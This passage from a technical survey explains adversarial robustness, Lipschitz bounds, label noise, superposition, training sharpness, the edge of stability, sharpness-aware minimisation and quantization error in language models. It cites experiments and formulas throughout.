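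*Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why* (2024) reports the opposite pattern, which it calls *delayed robustness*. A network began to classify PGD-attacked images correctly after about 10,000 training steps, and after 200,000 steps it was almost as accurate on them as on unaltered images. The paper notes that robustness doesn't always emerge this way. According to *GrokAlign* (2025), standard training cannot keep the Jacobian norm within a limit, even with weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each step. *GrokAlign* therefore adds the norm to the loss as a penalty.

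*Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) found little change in either direction when it tested saved versions of SwAV and MoCoV3, two networks that learn from images without labels. Longer training raised accuracy by only about 1 percentage point against perturbations designed for each image. Against a single perturbation designed to work on all images, accuracy rose from 33% to 40% for SwAV and from 41% to 48% for MoCoV3. Accuracy on unperturbed images rose by much more than the 1 point gained against image-specific perturbations, so the share of images that a network classified correctly only without such a perturbation must have grown.

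These experiments used different kinds of data, networks and attacks, so they can't show what determines whether ordinary training raises or lowers robust accuracy. They do show that neither effect always occurs.

### A lower bound on the Lipschitz constant

If the labels contain noise, there is a limit to how smooth a very close fit can be. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, consider n training examples with d input values each, labels between −1 and 1, and a family of functions with p adjustable parameters. Let σ² now stand for the noise level, the average variance of the label for a given input. Even a function that gives the correct average label for every input has a mean squared error of about σ² on the training data. With high probability, every function f in the family with a training error of σ² − ε or less satisfies

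Lip(f) ≥ C · (ε/σ) · √(nd/p),

where Lip(f) is the Lipschitz constant and C stands for constants and logarithmic factors.

The proof relies on *isoperimetry*, a property of many high-dimensional distributions, including Gaussians and uniform distributions on spheres, that makes a smooth function almost constant over most of the distribution. For d-dimensional inputs with typical length 1, a function with Lipschitz constant L differs from its mean by at least a fixed amount with probability at most about exp(−d/L²). To fit n random labels of +1 and −1, the function must be far from its mean on a large share of the examples, which has probability at most about exp(−nd/L²). A family with p parameters of limited size behaves like a collection of roughly eᵖ functions. The probability that any of them fits the labels is then at most about exp(p − nd/L²), which is tiny unless L is at least around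 √(nd/p).

MNIST has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each. For an exact fit to random labels, ε/σ is 1, and setting C to 1 gives the following bounds.

| Parameters | Lower bound on the Lipschitz constant | Shortest distance over which the output could go from −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 28 | 0.07 |
| 1 million | 6.9 | 0.29 |
| 10 million | 2.2 | 0.92 |
| 47 million | 1 | 2 |

Two random inputs of length 1 are about 1.4 apart. If a network has one parameter per example, the function it computes must be steep enough somewhere to reverse its output over a twentieth of that distance. Fitting n examples with d-dimensional inputs smoothly requires about nd parameters, d times as many as fitting them without requiring smoothness.

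The theorem implies that a smooth exact fit requires a large network, but not that large networks are smooth. Bubeck and Sellke construct a smooth exact fit with n(d + 1) parameters by placing a small bump at each training input, but training may produce a different function. For example, multiplying the last layer's weights in a classifier by 10 makes the Lipschitz constant ten times as large without changing the number of parameters or the training accuracy. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) also stresses that the theorem predicts only that a smooth fit may exist. Depth can also make networks less smooth. *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* (2026) finds that the Lipschitz constants of deep networks that rescale the signals between layers explode with respect to both inputs and weights.

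The bound applies only to the function's steepest slope. Bubeck and Sellke point out that a function can fit the data exactly even if its average squared slope is exponentially small. A network can therefore have a low average Jacobian norm, like those that Novak and colleagues measured, and still have a very large Lipschitz constant.

The bound requires label noise, because without it the family might contain a smooth function that fits the data perfectly. It also requires parameters of limited size and inputs that satisfy isoperimetry or come from a mixture of a few distributions that do. According to *Does Order Matter* (2026), later work has extended the result from squared error to common classification losses and derived bounds for more general data. One of these bounds holds for any distribution with a limited range and is of order n^(1/d). For MNIST, n^(1/d) is 1.01, so the bound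 is very weak.

Bubeck and Sellke compare their theorem with real data but call the comparison highly speculative. Images vary in far fewer ways than their number of pixels suggests, so they replace d with an effective dimension. For MNIST they assume this is between 15 and 150, so the theorem requires 1 to 10 million parameters. In the MNIST experiments of Madry and colleagues, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at around 3 million, which roughly agrees with the prediction.

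Bubeck and Sellke estimate that a robust network for ImageNet would need 10 to 100 billion parameters, compared with 0.1 to 1 billion in the robust networks of the time. This estimate assumes an effective dimension of a few thousand. They cite another study that estimates the effective dimension at about 40, which would reduce the requirement to around 0.6 billion parameters, a size that some robust networks already had. Without a reliable effective dimension, we can't use the theorem to determine whether ImageNet networks are too small to be robust.

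### Fitting wrong labels

A more direct argument shows why noisy labels make exact fits fragile. If one picture of a cat has the label "dog", a network that fits this label must have a "dog" region around or at that picture, and an attacker can move similar cat pictures into it. Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, turn this into a theorem about all classifiers, whatever their structure. Suppose that the inputs lie in N equally likely clusters of radius ρ, each containing a single class, and that each training label is wrong with probability η. If the number of training examples is at least

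(N/η) · ln(N/δ),

then with probability 1 − δ every cluster contains a mislabelled training example. Any input in a cluster is within 2ρ of that example, so a classifier that fits the training data exactly has no robust accuracy at all against perturbations of size 2ρ. With 100 clusters and 1% wrong labels, about 76,000 examples are enough for a probability of 95%. Clean accuracy can still be almost perfect, because the regions with wrong labels can be extremely small.

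Sanyal and colleagues tested how fitting wrong labels affects robustness, using two MNIST images, a zero and a one. They produced 4,000 training examples by adding random noise to these images, then changed some of the labels. With little pixel noise, the mislabelled examples were too similar to the others for the network to fit them, and it remained accurate and robust. With more pixel noise, it fitted every label. As the proportion of changed labels increased, its test error stayed near zero over a range of proportions, but its error under attack rose steeply. Early in training, when the network had fitted the correct labels but not the wrong ones, far fewer attacks succeeded.

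On the full MNIST dataset, too, label noise raised the error under attack much faster than the ordinary test error. When 15% of the training labels were random, ordinary training fitted all of them. An adversarially trained network misclassified 997 training images, of which 994 had random labels. Sanyal and colleagues conclude that adversarial training avoids memorising some label noise. But the network still fitted most of the wrong labels, since about 8,100 of the 9,000 randomly labelled images would have received a wrong label.

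Failing to fit unusual examples can also reduce accuracy. A training algorithm cannot easily distinguish an unusual but correctly labelled picture of a cat from a labelling mistake. Sanyal and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks misclassified some rare training images, as well as test images that closely resembled them. This may partly explain why adversarial training lowers accuracy on unperturbed images.

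Both MNIST and CIFAR-10 contain real labelling mistakes, but Sanyal and colleagues say that networks are much more vulnerable in practice than memorised mistakes alone could explain, and that removing them would not make the networks robust. *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (2022) strengthens their theorem, but its experiments show that human labelling mistakes harm robustness less than the same number of uniformly random ones. Experiments with random labels may therefore exaggerate the effect in real datasets.

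### Exact fits to noiseless data

Fitting the training data exactly can reduce robustness even if every label is correct. In *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*, Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021) studied linear regression with more features than examples. Many sets of weights then fit the data exactly, and gradient descent started from zero finds the smallest set. In their setup, the features are independent and normally distributed, the true weights have length 1, and the targets contain no noise. The adversary can move an input by up to ε, but only in directions that leave the true target unchanged.

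The error in the fitted weights has two parts. Let a be the error along the direction of the true weights, and b the length of the part at right angles to it. The ordinary mean squared error is a² + b², and the worst-case error is

a² + (1 + ε²)b² + √(8/π)·εb√(a² + b²).

The adversary can exploit only b, so b matters more in the worst case. A ridge penalty λ shrinks the weights, which lowers b and raises a. With four times as many features as examples and ε = 0.4, the formulas give the following errors.

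| | Exact fit | Ridge, λ = 3.5 | All weights zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| a² | 0.56 | 0.77 | 1 |
| b² | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Ordinary error | 0.75 | 0.82 | 1 |
| Worst-case error | 1.02 | 0.96 | 1 |

The exact fit has the lowest ordinary error, but under attack its error is slightly higher than that of a model that ignores its input. The ridge model has a higher ordinary error than the exact fit and the lowest worst-case error. This trade-off is due to finite data. With unlimited data, the exact fit would recover the true weights, b would be zero, and the adversary would have no effect.

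Donhauser and colleagues found the same pattern in linear classifiers with adversarial training. A ridge penalty and early stopping each gave a lower robust error than training to an exact fit, and here they also lowered the ordinary error. Small neural networks trained to distinguish ones from threes in a cleaned version of MNIST were also more robust if training stopped early.

Donhauser and colleagues found that changing a moderate share of the training labels made an unpenalised linear classifier more robust, because it could no longer fit all the labels and so avoided the fragile exact fit. This doesn't contradict Sanyal and colleagues' theorem, which applies only when the classifier does fit the wrong labels. Donhauser and colleagues don't recommend adding wrong labels, since a well-chosen ridge penalty always worked better.

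Their theorems cover the exact fits that gradient descent finds in linear models. *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (2026) points out that other exact fits might be more robust.

### Superposition

Another explanation of adversarial examples is based on how networks store information. Researchers who study networks' inner workings often describe a layer's activity as a sum of *features*, each with its own direction. A layer with 20 units has room for only 20 directions at right angles to one another. However, if most features are absent from most inputs, the layer can represent many more than 20 features with little average error by letting their directions overlap. This is called *superposition*. The overlap causes interference, because activating one feature slightly activates others.

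An attacker can make many small interferences add up. Suppose 50 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.1, and the attacker can change them independently as long as the total change has length 1. Putting the whole change into one feature moves the target by 0.1. Spreading it equally changes each feature by 1/√50, which moves the target by 50 × 0.1/√50, or about 0.71.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this explanation in small networks that compress 100 features into 20 units and reconstruct them. They varied superposition by changing how often each feature was present. More superposition generally made the networks more vulnerable, apart from a temporary improvement when pairs of features occupied opposite directions. Adversarial training reduced superposition. In the ordinary network they examined in detail, the average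 interference between features was about twice that in its robust counterpart.

Nobody can yet control the amount of superposition in a realistic network, so Gorton and Lewis could test only whether adversarial training changes it in a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. They used sparse autoencoders, additional networks that reconstruct a layer's activity from a small number of features. The reconstructions were more accurate for networks trained against larger perturbations, which suggests that these networks have less superposition. Gorton and Lewis could think of no other explanation, but the activity of robust networks may vary in fewer directions, which would also make it easier to reconstruct.

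In the last group of layers of the ResNet-18, unaltered images activated 126 features on average and PGD-attacked images activated 351, as one would expect if the attack works through many interfering features. Images altered by a weaker, single-step attack activated only 128 there, although this attack also raised the number in earlier layers.

If superposition is the main cause of vulnerability, a network of fixed size could become robust only by representing fewer features. This would fit Bubeck and Sellke's conclusion that small networks cannot fit noisy data smoothly, although their theorem doesn't involve features. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they cannot measure how much superposition contributes in real networks. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) studies small models and vision transformers, and finds that the arrangement of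 overlapping features helps predict which classes are vulnerable and which attacks also work on other networks. It concludes that superposition is sufficient to cause vulnerability but may not be necessary, and that it may matter most when a network has little spare capacity.

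## How sensitivity to the weights changes during training

A closer fit can make a network more or less sensitive to its input, depending on the data, the network and the measure. Sensitivity to the weights changes more regularly, at least when each training step uses the whole training set. Sharpness, which measures this sensitivity as the largest eigenvalue λ of the Hessian of the loss, typically rises as the loss falls, until it reaches a limit that depends on the learning rate.

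### Progressive sharpening

The earlier model with two weights, whose output w₁w₂ should equal 1, shows much of this pattern. Its loss is ½(w₁w₂ − 1)². If both weights start at 0.1 and training takes very small steps, the weights stay equal. When both equal a, the Hessian has eigenvalues 3a² − 1 and 1 − a². The larger eigenvalue falls from 0.99 to 0.5 early in training, then rises to 2 as the model reaches an exact fit at a = 1.

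Sharpness rises because the output is the product of the two weights, so its slope with respect to each weight equals the other weight. Both weights have to grow to fit the example, and the slopes grow with them. If both weights start at 2 instead, training shrinks them and sharpness falls from 11 to 2.

In practice, networks nearly always start with small outputs and sharpen. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021), Cohen, Kaur and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 200 units on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, using squared loss and a very small learning rate. Apart from a brief early dip, sharpness rose until the network labelled 99% of the training images correctly. They call this *progressive sharpening*. *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) also describes a short dip followed by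 a sustained rise as typical.

When Cohen and colleagues trained a VGG network, a standard image classifier, on all of CIFAR-10 with steps that were in effect infinitely small, its sharpness rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6. Sharpness rose more in deeper networks and with larger training sets, and less in wider networks. The main exception to this rise was a network that combined squared loss with batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers. Its sharpness started high, dropped steeply and never returned to its initial value.

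Cohen and colleagues did not know why progressive sharpening occurs. A small training step changes the sharpness λ by about −η∇Lᵀ∇λ, so sharpness rises whenever the direction that lowers the loss also raises λ. This doesn't explain why networks meet that condition so often. According to *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026), researchers have had a proof for two-layer linear networks since 2022. The question is still open for realistic networks, and *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) criticizes earlier work for presuming progressive sharpening without defining its mechanism.

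### The edge of stability

Sharpness cannot rise indefinitely at a fixed learning rate. Take the one-dimensional loss L(w) = ½λ(w − w*)², which has curvature λ and its minimum at w*. Its gradient is λ(w − w*), so a step of gradient descent gives

new w − w* = (1 − ηλ)(w − w*).

The distance from the minimum shrinks only if 1 − ηλ lies between −1 and 1, which requires

λ < 2/η.

Above this threshold, each step overshoots the minimum and ends further away on the other side. With λ = 20, a learning rate of 0.09 multiplies the error by −0.8 at each step, and training converges. A learning rate of 0.11 multiplies it by −1.2, and after ten steps the error is about six times its starting size. For a quadratic loss with many weights, the same calculation applies separately along each eigenvector of the Hessian, so the largest eigenvalue determines whether training is stable.

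Cohen and colleagues trained their small network with η = 0.01, for which the threshold is 200. Once sharpness passed 200, the weights swung back and forth along the sharpest direction, further each time, and after about 215 steps the loss jumped. The loss then continued to fall, with many short-lived increases, while sharpness stayed at 200 or slightly above it. On a quadratic loss, training would have diverged. The researchers named this regime the *edge of stability* and found it in many kinds of network, including a small language model.

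The two-weight model shows how a network can avoid divergence. Let r = w₁w₂ − 1 be the error and S = w₁² + w₂², which equals the sharpness when r is zero. One step of gradient descent gives

new r = r(1 − ηS) + η²r²(1 + r),
new S = S − 4ηr − ηr²(4 − ηS).

If S is slightly above 2/η, r changes sign at every step and grows. The term −4ηr then largely cancels over two steps, but −ηr²(4 − ηS) is negative whatever the sign of r, so the oscillation reduces S until the model is stable again. For example, when η = 0.5, the threshold 2/η is 4. If the weights start at 2.2 and 0.45, S is 5.04, and the loss rises from 0.00005 to 0.48 in 12 steps. By step 20 the model has nearly reached a different exact fit, where S is about 2.9.

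In 2020, Aitor Lewkowycz and colleagues observed such jumps to flatter regions in real networks and called them catapults. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the edge of stability may be an endless series of small catapults, each of which undoes some progressive sharpening. *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026) points out that most existing theory explains only how training regulates itself near the threshold, not why it reaches the threshold from arbitrary starting weights. The paper proposes its own explanation for this.

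The learning rate thus acts like a constraint on sharpness. Cohen and colleagues trained a network with η = 2/200 until it reached the edge of stability, then cut η to 2/300. Sharpness immediately began to rise again and stopped only at the new threshold. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) report in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* that sharpness also rises in language models when developers lower the learning rate late in training, but they add that there is no definitive proof that language models follow the edge of stability.

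Keeping the VGG network below the edge of stability throughout training would require a learning rate below 2/2,227.6, or about 0.0009, and at least 16,622 steps. With a learning rate of 0.16, training took 329 steps. The sharpness threshold at that rate is 12.5, so two training runs with equally good fits can pass through regions of very different sharpness.

Most training uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which calculates each step from a small random batch of examples. Cohen and colleagues found that sharpness still settled near 2/η with large batches, but was lower with smaller batches and had no fixed level. *Edge of Stochastic Stability* reports that with smaller batches, the average curvature of a batch's loss in the direction of that batch's own gradient settles at 2/η instead.

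### Why sharpness can fall at the end of training

With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, sharpness often drops near the end of training. One can see why by splitting the Hessian into two terms. For a single example, let z be the model's output, ℓ(z) the loss, and ∇z and ∇²z the first and second derivatives of the output with respect to the weights. Applying the chain rule twice gives

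Hessian of the loss = ℓ″(z) ∇z∇zᵀ + ℓ′(z) ∇²z.

The first term, called the *output-curvature term* or Gauss–Newton term, combines the curvature of the loss as a function of the output with the gradient of the output with respect to the weights, ∇z. The second, the *residual term*, depends on how far the output is from its target. Cohen and colleagues found that the output-curvature term usually dominates, and that its ∇z∇zᵀ factor tends to grow throughout training.

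For the squared loss ½(z − y)², ℓ″ is always 1 and ℓ′ is the error z − y. As the fit improves, the residual term vanishes and the output-curvature term grows with ∇z∇zᵀ, so sharpness keeps rising. In the two-weight model, sharpness dips early because the residual term, which accounts for all of the initial sharpness, shrinks with the error.

For cross-entropy with two classes, ℓ″ = p(1 − p), where p is the model's probability for the correct label. This factor approaches zero as the model becomes confident. The table shows the formulas' results for the two-weight model, again with equal weights but with cross-entropy instead of squared loss.

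| Output z | Largest eigenvalue of ∇z∇zᵀ | p(1 − p) | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.045 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.0066 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.000045 | 0.0009 |

Sharpness dips, rises slightly and then falls almost to zero, although the output's slopes grow throughout. In a network that distinguished aeroplanes from cars, Cohen and colleagues also found that sharpness fell late in training while the largest eigenvalue of the average ∇z∇zᵀ was still rising. The network's outputs were becoming more sensitive to the weights while its loss was becoming less sensitive to them. Scaling up the weights of the logistic classifier in the previous section likewise made its output more sensitive to its inputs and its loss less sensitive to them.

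The factor p(1 − p) can also make sharpness rise if the model cannot separate the classes. *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data* (2026) proves that, for certain starting weights and learning rates, the sharpness of a very small network increases at every step until it exceeds 2/η. Training this network moves some of the scores closer to zero, where p(1 − p) is largest.

Confidence doesn't explain every fall in sharpness, however. With cross-entropy and batches of eight images, Cohen and colleagues saw sharpness fall for most of training, starting when training accuracy was just 66%.

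### The dispute over flat minima

Many researchers have hoped that sharpness would also indicate how well a network performs on new data. If the test loss is a slightly shifted copy of the training loss, the shift raises the loss only a little at a flat minimum but a lot at a sharp one. Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues tested this idea on six networks in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (2016). They trained each network separately with batches of 256 examples and with batches containing 10% of the training data, until the loss stopped improving.

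This measure of sharpness is 100(L_max − L)/(1 + L), where L is the loss at the unchanged weights and L_max is the highest loss found when every weight w can change by up to 0.001(|w| + 1).

| Data and network | Test accuracy, small batches | Test accuracy, large batches | Sharpness, small batches | Sharpness, large batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 98.0% | 97.8% | 1.2 | 205 |
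| TIMIT (speech), fully connected | 64.0% | 59.5% | 1.4 | 311 |
| CIFAR-10, shallow convolutional | 80.0% | 77.3% | 29 | 707 |
| CIFAR-10, deep convolutional | 89.2% | 87.3% | 8.7 | 925 |
| CIFAR-100, shallow convolutional | 49.6% | 46.5% | 30 | 259 |
| CIFAR-100, deep convolutional | 63.1% | 57.8% | 13 | 422 |

Large batches led to sharper minima and lower test accuracy in all six cases, although training accuracy was close to 100% with either batch size. Keskar and colleagues argued that the noise in small-batch gradients drives the weights out of sharp minima. But the increase in sharpness is a poor predictor of the loss of accuracy. On MNIST, sharpness rose by a factor of 167 and accuracy fell by 0.2 points, while on CIFAR-100 the shallow network's sharpness rose by a factor of 9 and its accuracy fell by 3.1 points.

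Larger batches also mean fewer weight updates in each pass through the training data. One pass through the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images gives 196 updates with batches of 256, but ten with batches of 5,000. *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) attributes the drop in accuracy with large batches to this shortage of updates. According to the survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021), adjusting the number of updates can eliminate the drop, and ImageNet training with batches of up to 8,192 images lost no accuracy when the learning rate was suitable.

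Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) raised a more basic objection in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*. They showed that one can make a network's minimum arbitrarily sharp without changing the function it computes. Their argument uses rectifier units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, so multiplying a unit's input by a positive number c also multiplies its output by c. Multiplying all the weights going into a layer of these units by c and dividing the outgoing weights by c therefore leaves every prediction unchanged.

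The curvature does change, however, because a change of δ in the outgoing weights now has the same effect as a change of cδ had before. The curvature with respect to those weights is therefore c² times as large, or 10,000 times as large when c = 100. The Hessian's largest eigenvalue is at least as large as the curvature in any direction, so sharpness grows without limit as c increases, while test accuracy stays the same. The measure that Keskar and colleagues used allows larger changes to larger weights, but this only partly solves the problem. In the two-weight model, replacing weights of 1 and 1 with 10 and 0.1 raises the largest eigenvalue by a factor of 50 and their measure by a factor of 9.

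Sharpness alone therefore cannot determine how well a network generalises. It still measures sensitivity to the weights, because adding noise of a fixed size to the weights reduces the rescaled network's performance more than the original's. Sharpness may also still predict test accuracy among the networks that training normally produces. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (Foret, Kleiner and colleagues, 2020) cites a 2019 comparison of 40 measures, in which one based on sharpness had the highest correlation with generalisation.

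Later researchers proposed *adaptive sharpness*, which measures sensitivity to changes in proportion to each weight's size. Rescaling then doesn't affect the measure, since raising w₁ by 1% raises the product w₁w₂ by 1% whether w₁ is 1 or 10. Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues tested several versions of adaptive sharpness in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023), mostly on transformers. They found that it did not correlate well with generalisation, and correlated more with training settings such as the learning rate, which can help or hurt generalisation depending on the task. In several cases, the sharper networks did better on data that differed from the training data.

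The evidence from fine-tuned language models supports the opposite conclusion. Rofin and colleagues cite two papers, from 2024 and 2026, in which sharper models performed worse after fine-tuning, both on data like the fine-tuning data and on other data. The relationship between sharpness and performance probably depends on the type of model and on what else differs between the models compared.

### Sharpness-aware minimisation

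Whatever sharpness predicts, one can also try to reduce it directly. *Sharpness-aware minimisation* (SAM), which Foret and colleagues introduced, looks for weights whose whole neighbourhood has a low loss:

min over w of max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + δ).

This is a robust counterpart in which the decision is the weights w and the uncertainty set contains every implementation error δ of length at most ρ. Foret and colleagues motivate it with a generalisation bound. Under some technical conditions, with high probability, the expected loss on new data is at most this worst-case training loss plus a term that increases with ‖w‖²/ρ². Because of that term, they also penalise large weights.

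In the two-weight model, this reduces nominal performance only slightly. The table gives the ordinary training loss and the highest loss within a distance of ρ = 0.1.

| Weights | Training loss | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0.1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 0.0107 |
| 0.9975 and 0.9975 (robust optimum) | 0.0000125 | 0.00995 |

Nearly all of the reduction in worst-case loss comes from choosing a flatter exact fit, which does not increase the training loss. The robust optimum lowers the worst-case loss slightly further but increases the training loss by 0.0000125. Large networks also have many sets of weights that fit the training data almost equally well, so SAM can often reduce sharpness while barely increasing the training loss.

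Finding the exact worst δ would be too slow, so SAM approximates the loss near w by a straight line:

L(w + δ) ≈ L(w) + δᵀ∇L(w).

Among all δ of length ρ, the one that points along the gradient makes this largest. Each update then has two steps:

1. Calculate the gradient at the current weights and set δ̂ = ρ∇L(w)/‖∇L(w)‖.
2. Calculate the gradient at w + δ̂ and apply it to the original weights: new w = w − η∇L(w + δ̂).

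As in adversarial training, the second step treats the perturbation δ̂ as fixed, although it depends on w. When Foret and colleagues included the terms for this dependence in an initial test, the results were worse.

The straight-line approximation is used only to choose δ̂. The second step evaluates the real loss at the displaced weights, where

L(w + δ̂) ≈ L(w) + ρ‖∇L(w)‖ + ½ρ²κ,

and κ is the curvature in the direction of the gradient. SAM can therefore respond to curvature without calculating the Hessian. In a test on CIFAR-10, the largest eigenvalue at the end of training was about 24 without SAM and 1.0 with it.

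SAM also reduced test error in almost all of Foret and colleagues' experiments. The table shows some of their results for networks trained from scratch. Where they tried several training lengths, it gives the best figure for each method.

| Network and data | Error without SAM | Error with SAM |
|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 2.2% | 1.6% |
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-100 | 15.8% | 12.8% |
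| PyramidNet with ShakeDrop, CIFAR-100 | 10.6% | 10.3% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 22.3% | 20.9% |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 20.3% | 18.4% |

SAM improved accuracy much more when many training labels were wrong. When 80% of the CIFAR-10 training labels were randomly changed, ordinary training reached 26.2% accuracy on correctly labelled test images and SAM reached 77.9%.

These gains may not come from flatness as the min-max formula defines it. The formula uses one perturbation for the whole training set, but in practice SAM calculates a separate one for each batch or an even smaller group of examples. Foret and colleagues found that smaller groups tended to give better test accuracy, and that sharpness measured on small groups predicted generalisation better than sharpness measured on the full training set. An exact solution of the robust counterpart might therefore generalise worse than this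 approximation.

SAM needs two gradient calculations per update, compared with one in ordinary training and eleven in typical PGD training. To compensate, Foret and colleagues gave ordinary training up to twice as many passes through the data in their CIFAR experiments. On ImageNet, ResNet-152 had an error of 18.5% after 200 passes with SAM and 20.9% after 400 passes without it, which require about the same computation.

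SAM doubles the computation, which is a serious obstacle for large language models. Rofin and colleagues nevertheless list it among the ways to limit sharpness in pretraining, so that fine-tuning, which changes the weights as rounding does, causes less damage. Some versions of SAM reduce the computation by perturbing the weights only at some steps, and others by perturbing only some of the weights. Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Layer Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficient Fine-Tuning*, instead select a few layers at each step, favouring those with large gradients, and skip the gradient calculations for the rest. When they fine-tuned a large language model, an average of 21% of the weights took part in each step. Across their experiments, the method matched the accuracy of comparable methods and cut training time by up to 25.8% compared with standard SAM. If SAM doubles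 training time, the method still takes considerably longer than ordinary training.

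## Language models whose weights are rounded after training

Developers usually train a language model with 16 or 32 bits for each weight, then round the weights to 8, 4 or even 3 bits before deploying it. This is called *post-training quantization*. Rounding from 16 bits to 4 shrinks a model with 7 billion weights from 14 gigabytes to 3.5. The rounded model often runs faster too, because the main delay in producing text is moving the weights from memory to the processor.

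Rounding changes nearly every weight slightly, so it does more damage to a model that is more sensitive to small changes in its weights. This sensitivity, called sharpness, tends to rise during training, which suggests that longer training could make models harder to round without damage. Researchers disagree about whether the amount of training itself has this effect.

### Rounding as a bounded perturbation

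The simplest method stores each weight w as a b-bit whole number between −Q and Q, where Q = 2^(b−1) − 1. The step size s is the largest absolute weight divided by Q. The stored number is the whole number nearest to w/s, and multiplying it by s gives the rounded weight. The table shows this calculation for four weights.

| Original weight | Rounded to 4 bits (s = 0.1) | Rounded to 3 bits (s = 0.233) |
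|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| −0.33 | −0.30 | −0.233 |
| 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.233 |
| 0.04 | 0 | 0 |

Rounding moves each weight by at most half a step, so the errors lie in a box, like the coefficient errors in Soyster's linear programs. A single large weight increases the step, and therefore the possible error, for all the others. If the first weight were 2.10, the 4-bit step would be 0.3 and the third weight would round to zero. Practical methods therefore divide the weights into small groups, typically of 128, and give each group its own step.

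GPTQ, a popular method that most of the experiments below use, is designed to preserve the outputs of each layer rather than the weights. Suppose two weights of 0.14 always receive equal inputs, so only their sum affects the output, and the rounding step is 0.1. Rounding both to the nearest step lowers their sum from 0.28 to 0.20. Rounding one of them up to 0.2 gives 0.30, which is closer, although that weight moves by more than half a step.

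Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, estimate the damage from a change δ in the weights by the second-order term ½ δᵀHδ, because the gradient is small after long training. If the rounding errors were independent and spread evenly between −s/2 and s/2, each would have variance s²/12, and the average increase would be

(s²/24) × (sum of the eigenvalues of H).

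Under this approximation, rounding damage depends on the sum of the eigenvalues, called the *trace*, rather than on sharpness, which is the largest eigenvalue. Going from 4 bits to 3 makes the step 7/3 times as large, which multiplies the damage by about 5.4.

Language models learn to predict the next *token*, a word or part of a word. Their loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The *quantization error* is the loss after rounding minus the loss before. An error of 0.2 means that the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the correct tokens falls by 18%. Some researchers instead report the percentage rise in *perplexity*, which is e raised to the power of the loss, and others divide the error by the original loss. Dividing by the original loss makes well-trained models look slightly worse, because their original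 loss is lower. For example, an error of 0.1 is 3.3% of a loss of 3.0 but 4% of a loss of 2.5.

### The claim that more text makes rounding worse

Two papers from November 2024 concluded that models lose more from rounding when they have trained on more text. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, trained models with 30 to 220 million parameters on 1.5 to 26 billion tokens, then rounded them with GPTQ. The following formula fitted the quantization error closely:

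error = C · (D^0.51 / N^0.34) · e^(−P/0.59).

Here D is the number of training tokens, N the number of parameters, P the number of bits after rounding, and C a constant. The result also held for two other rounding methods.

Ouyang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs*, used larger, existing models. They took 20 checkpoints (versions saved during training) from each of six Pythia models, which have 160 million to 12 billion parameters. The last checkpoints had been trained on 206 billion tokens. Their formula depends differently on the number of bits but has similar effects.

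| Change | Effect on the error, Kumar and colleagues | Effect on the error, Ouyang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as many training tokens | +42% | +44% |
| Twice as many parameters | −21% | −15% |
| 3 bits instead of 4 | 5.4 times as large | 4.9 times as large |

The last row is close to the second-order estimate of 5.4, although that estimate applies only roughly to GPTQ because its rounding errors are not independent.

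If the error keeps growing with the amount of training text, D, more training must eventually make the rounded model worse. In the fit by Kumar and colleagues, the loss before rounding falls roughly like B/√D towards a fixed level, while the error grows roughly like K√D, where K depends on the model's size and the number of bits. The sum is smallest at D = B/K, and training on more text than that raises the rounded model's loss. Each additional bit multiplies this value of D by about 5.4, so at 8 bits it is far beyond any realistic amount of text. In the experiments, more training did eventually raise the smallest model's loss after coarse rounding.

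Ouyang and colleagues extrapolated to models trained on 100 trillion tokens, which they expected by 2025 or 2026. For a model with 7 billion parameters at 4 bits, their formula gives an error of about 1.1, enough to triple the perplexity. They predicted that a model with 70 billion parameters would reach an error of 0.2 after 17 trillion tokens.

They attributed the trend to how much training itself changes the weights. Early in training, the weights change a lot between checkpoints, so the model has to work with a wide range of values. Later they may change only in the third or fourth decimal place, and rounding moves them well outside their recent range. But the weights also change less when the learning rate is lower, so this does not show that the amount of text is responsible. Kumar and colleagues suggested that a model trained on more text stores more information in each weight, and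 mentioned rising sharpness as another possible cause.

### The learning rate as an alternative explanation

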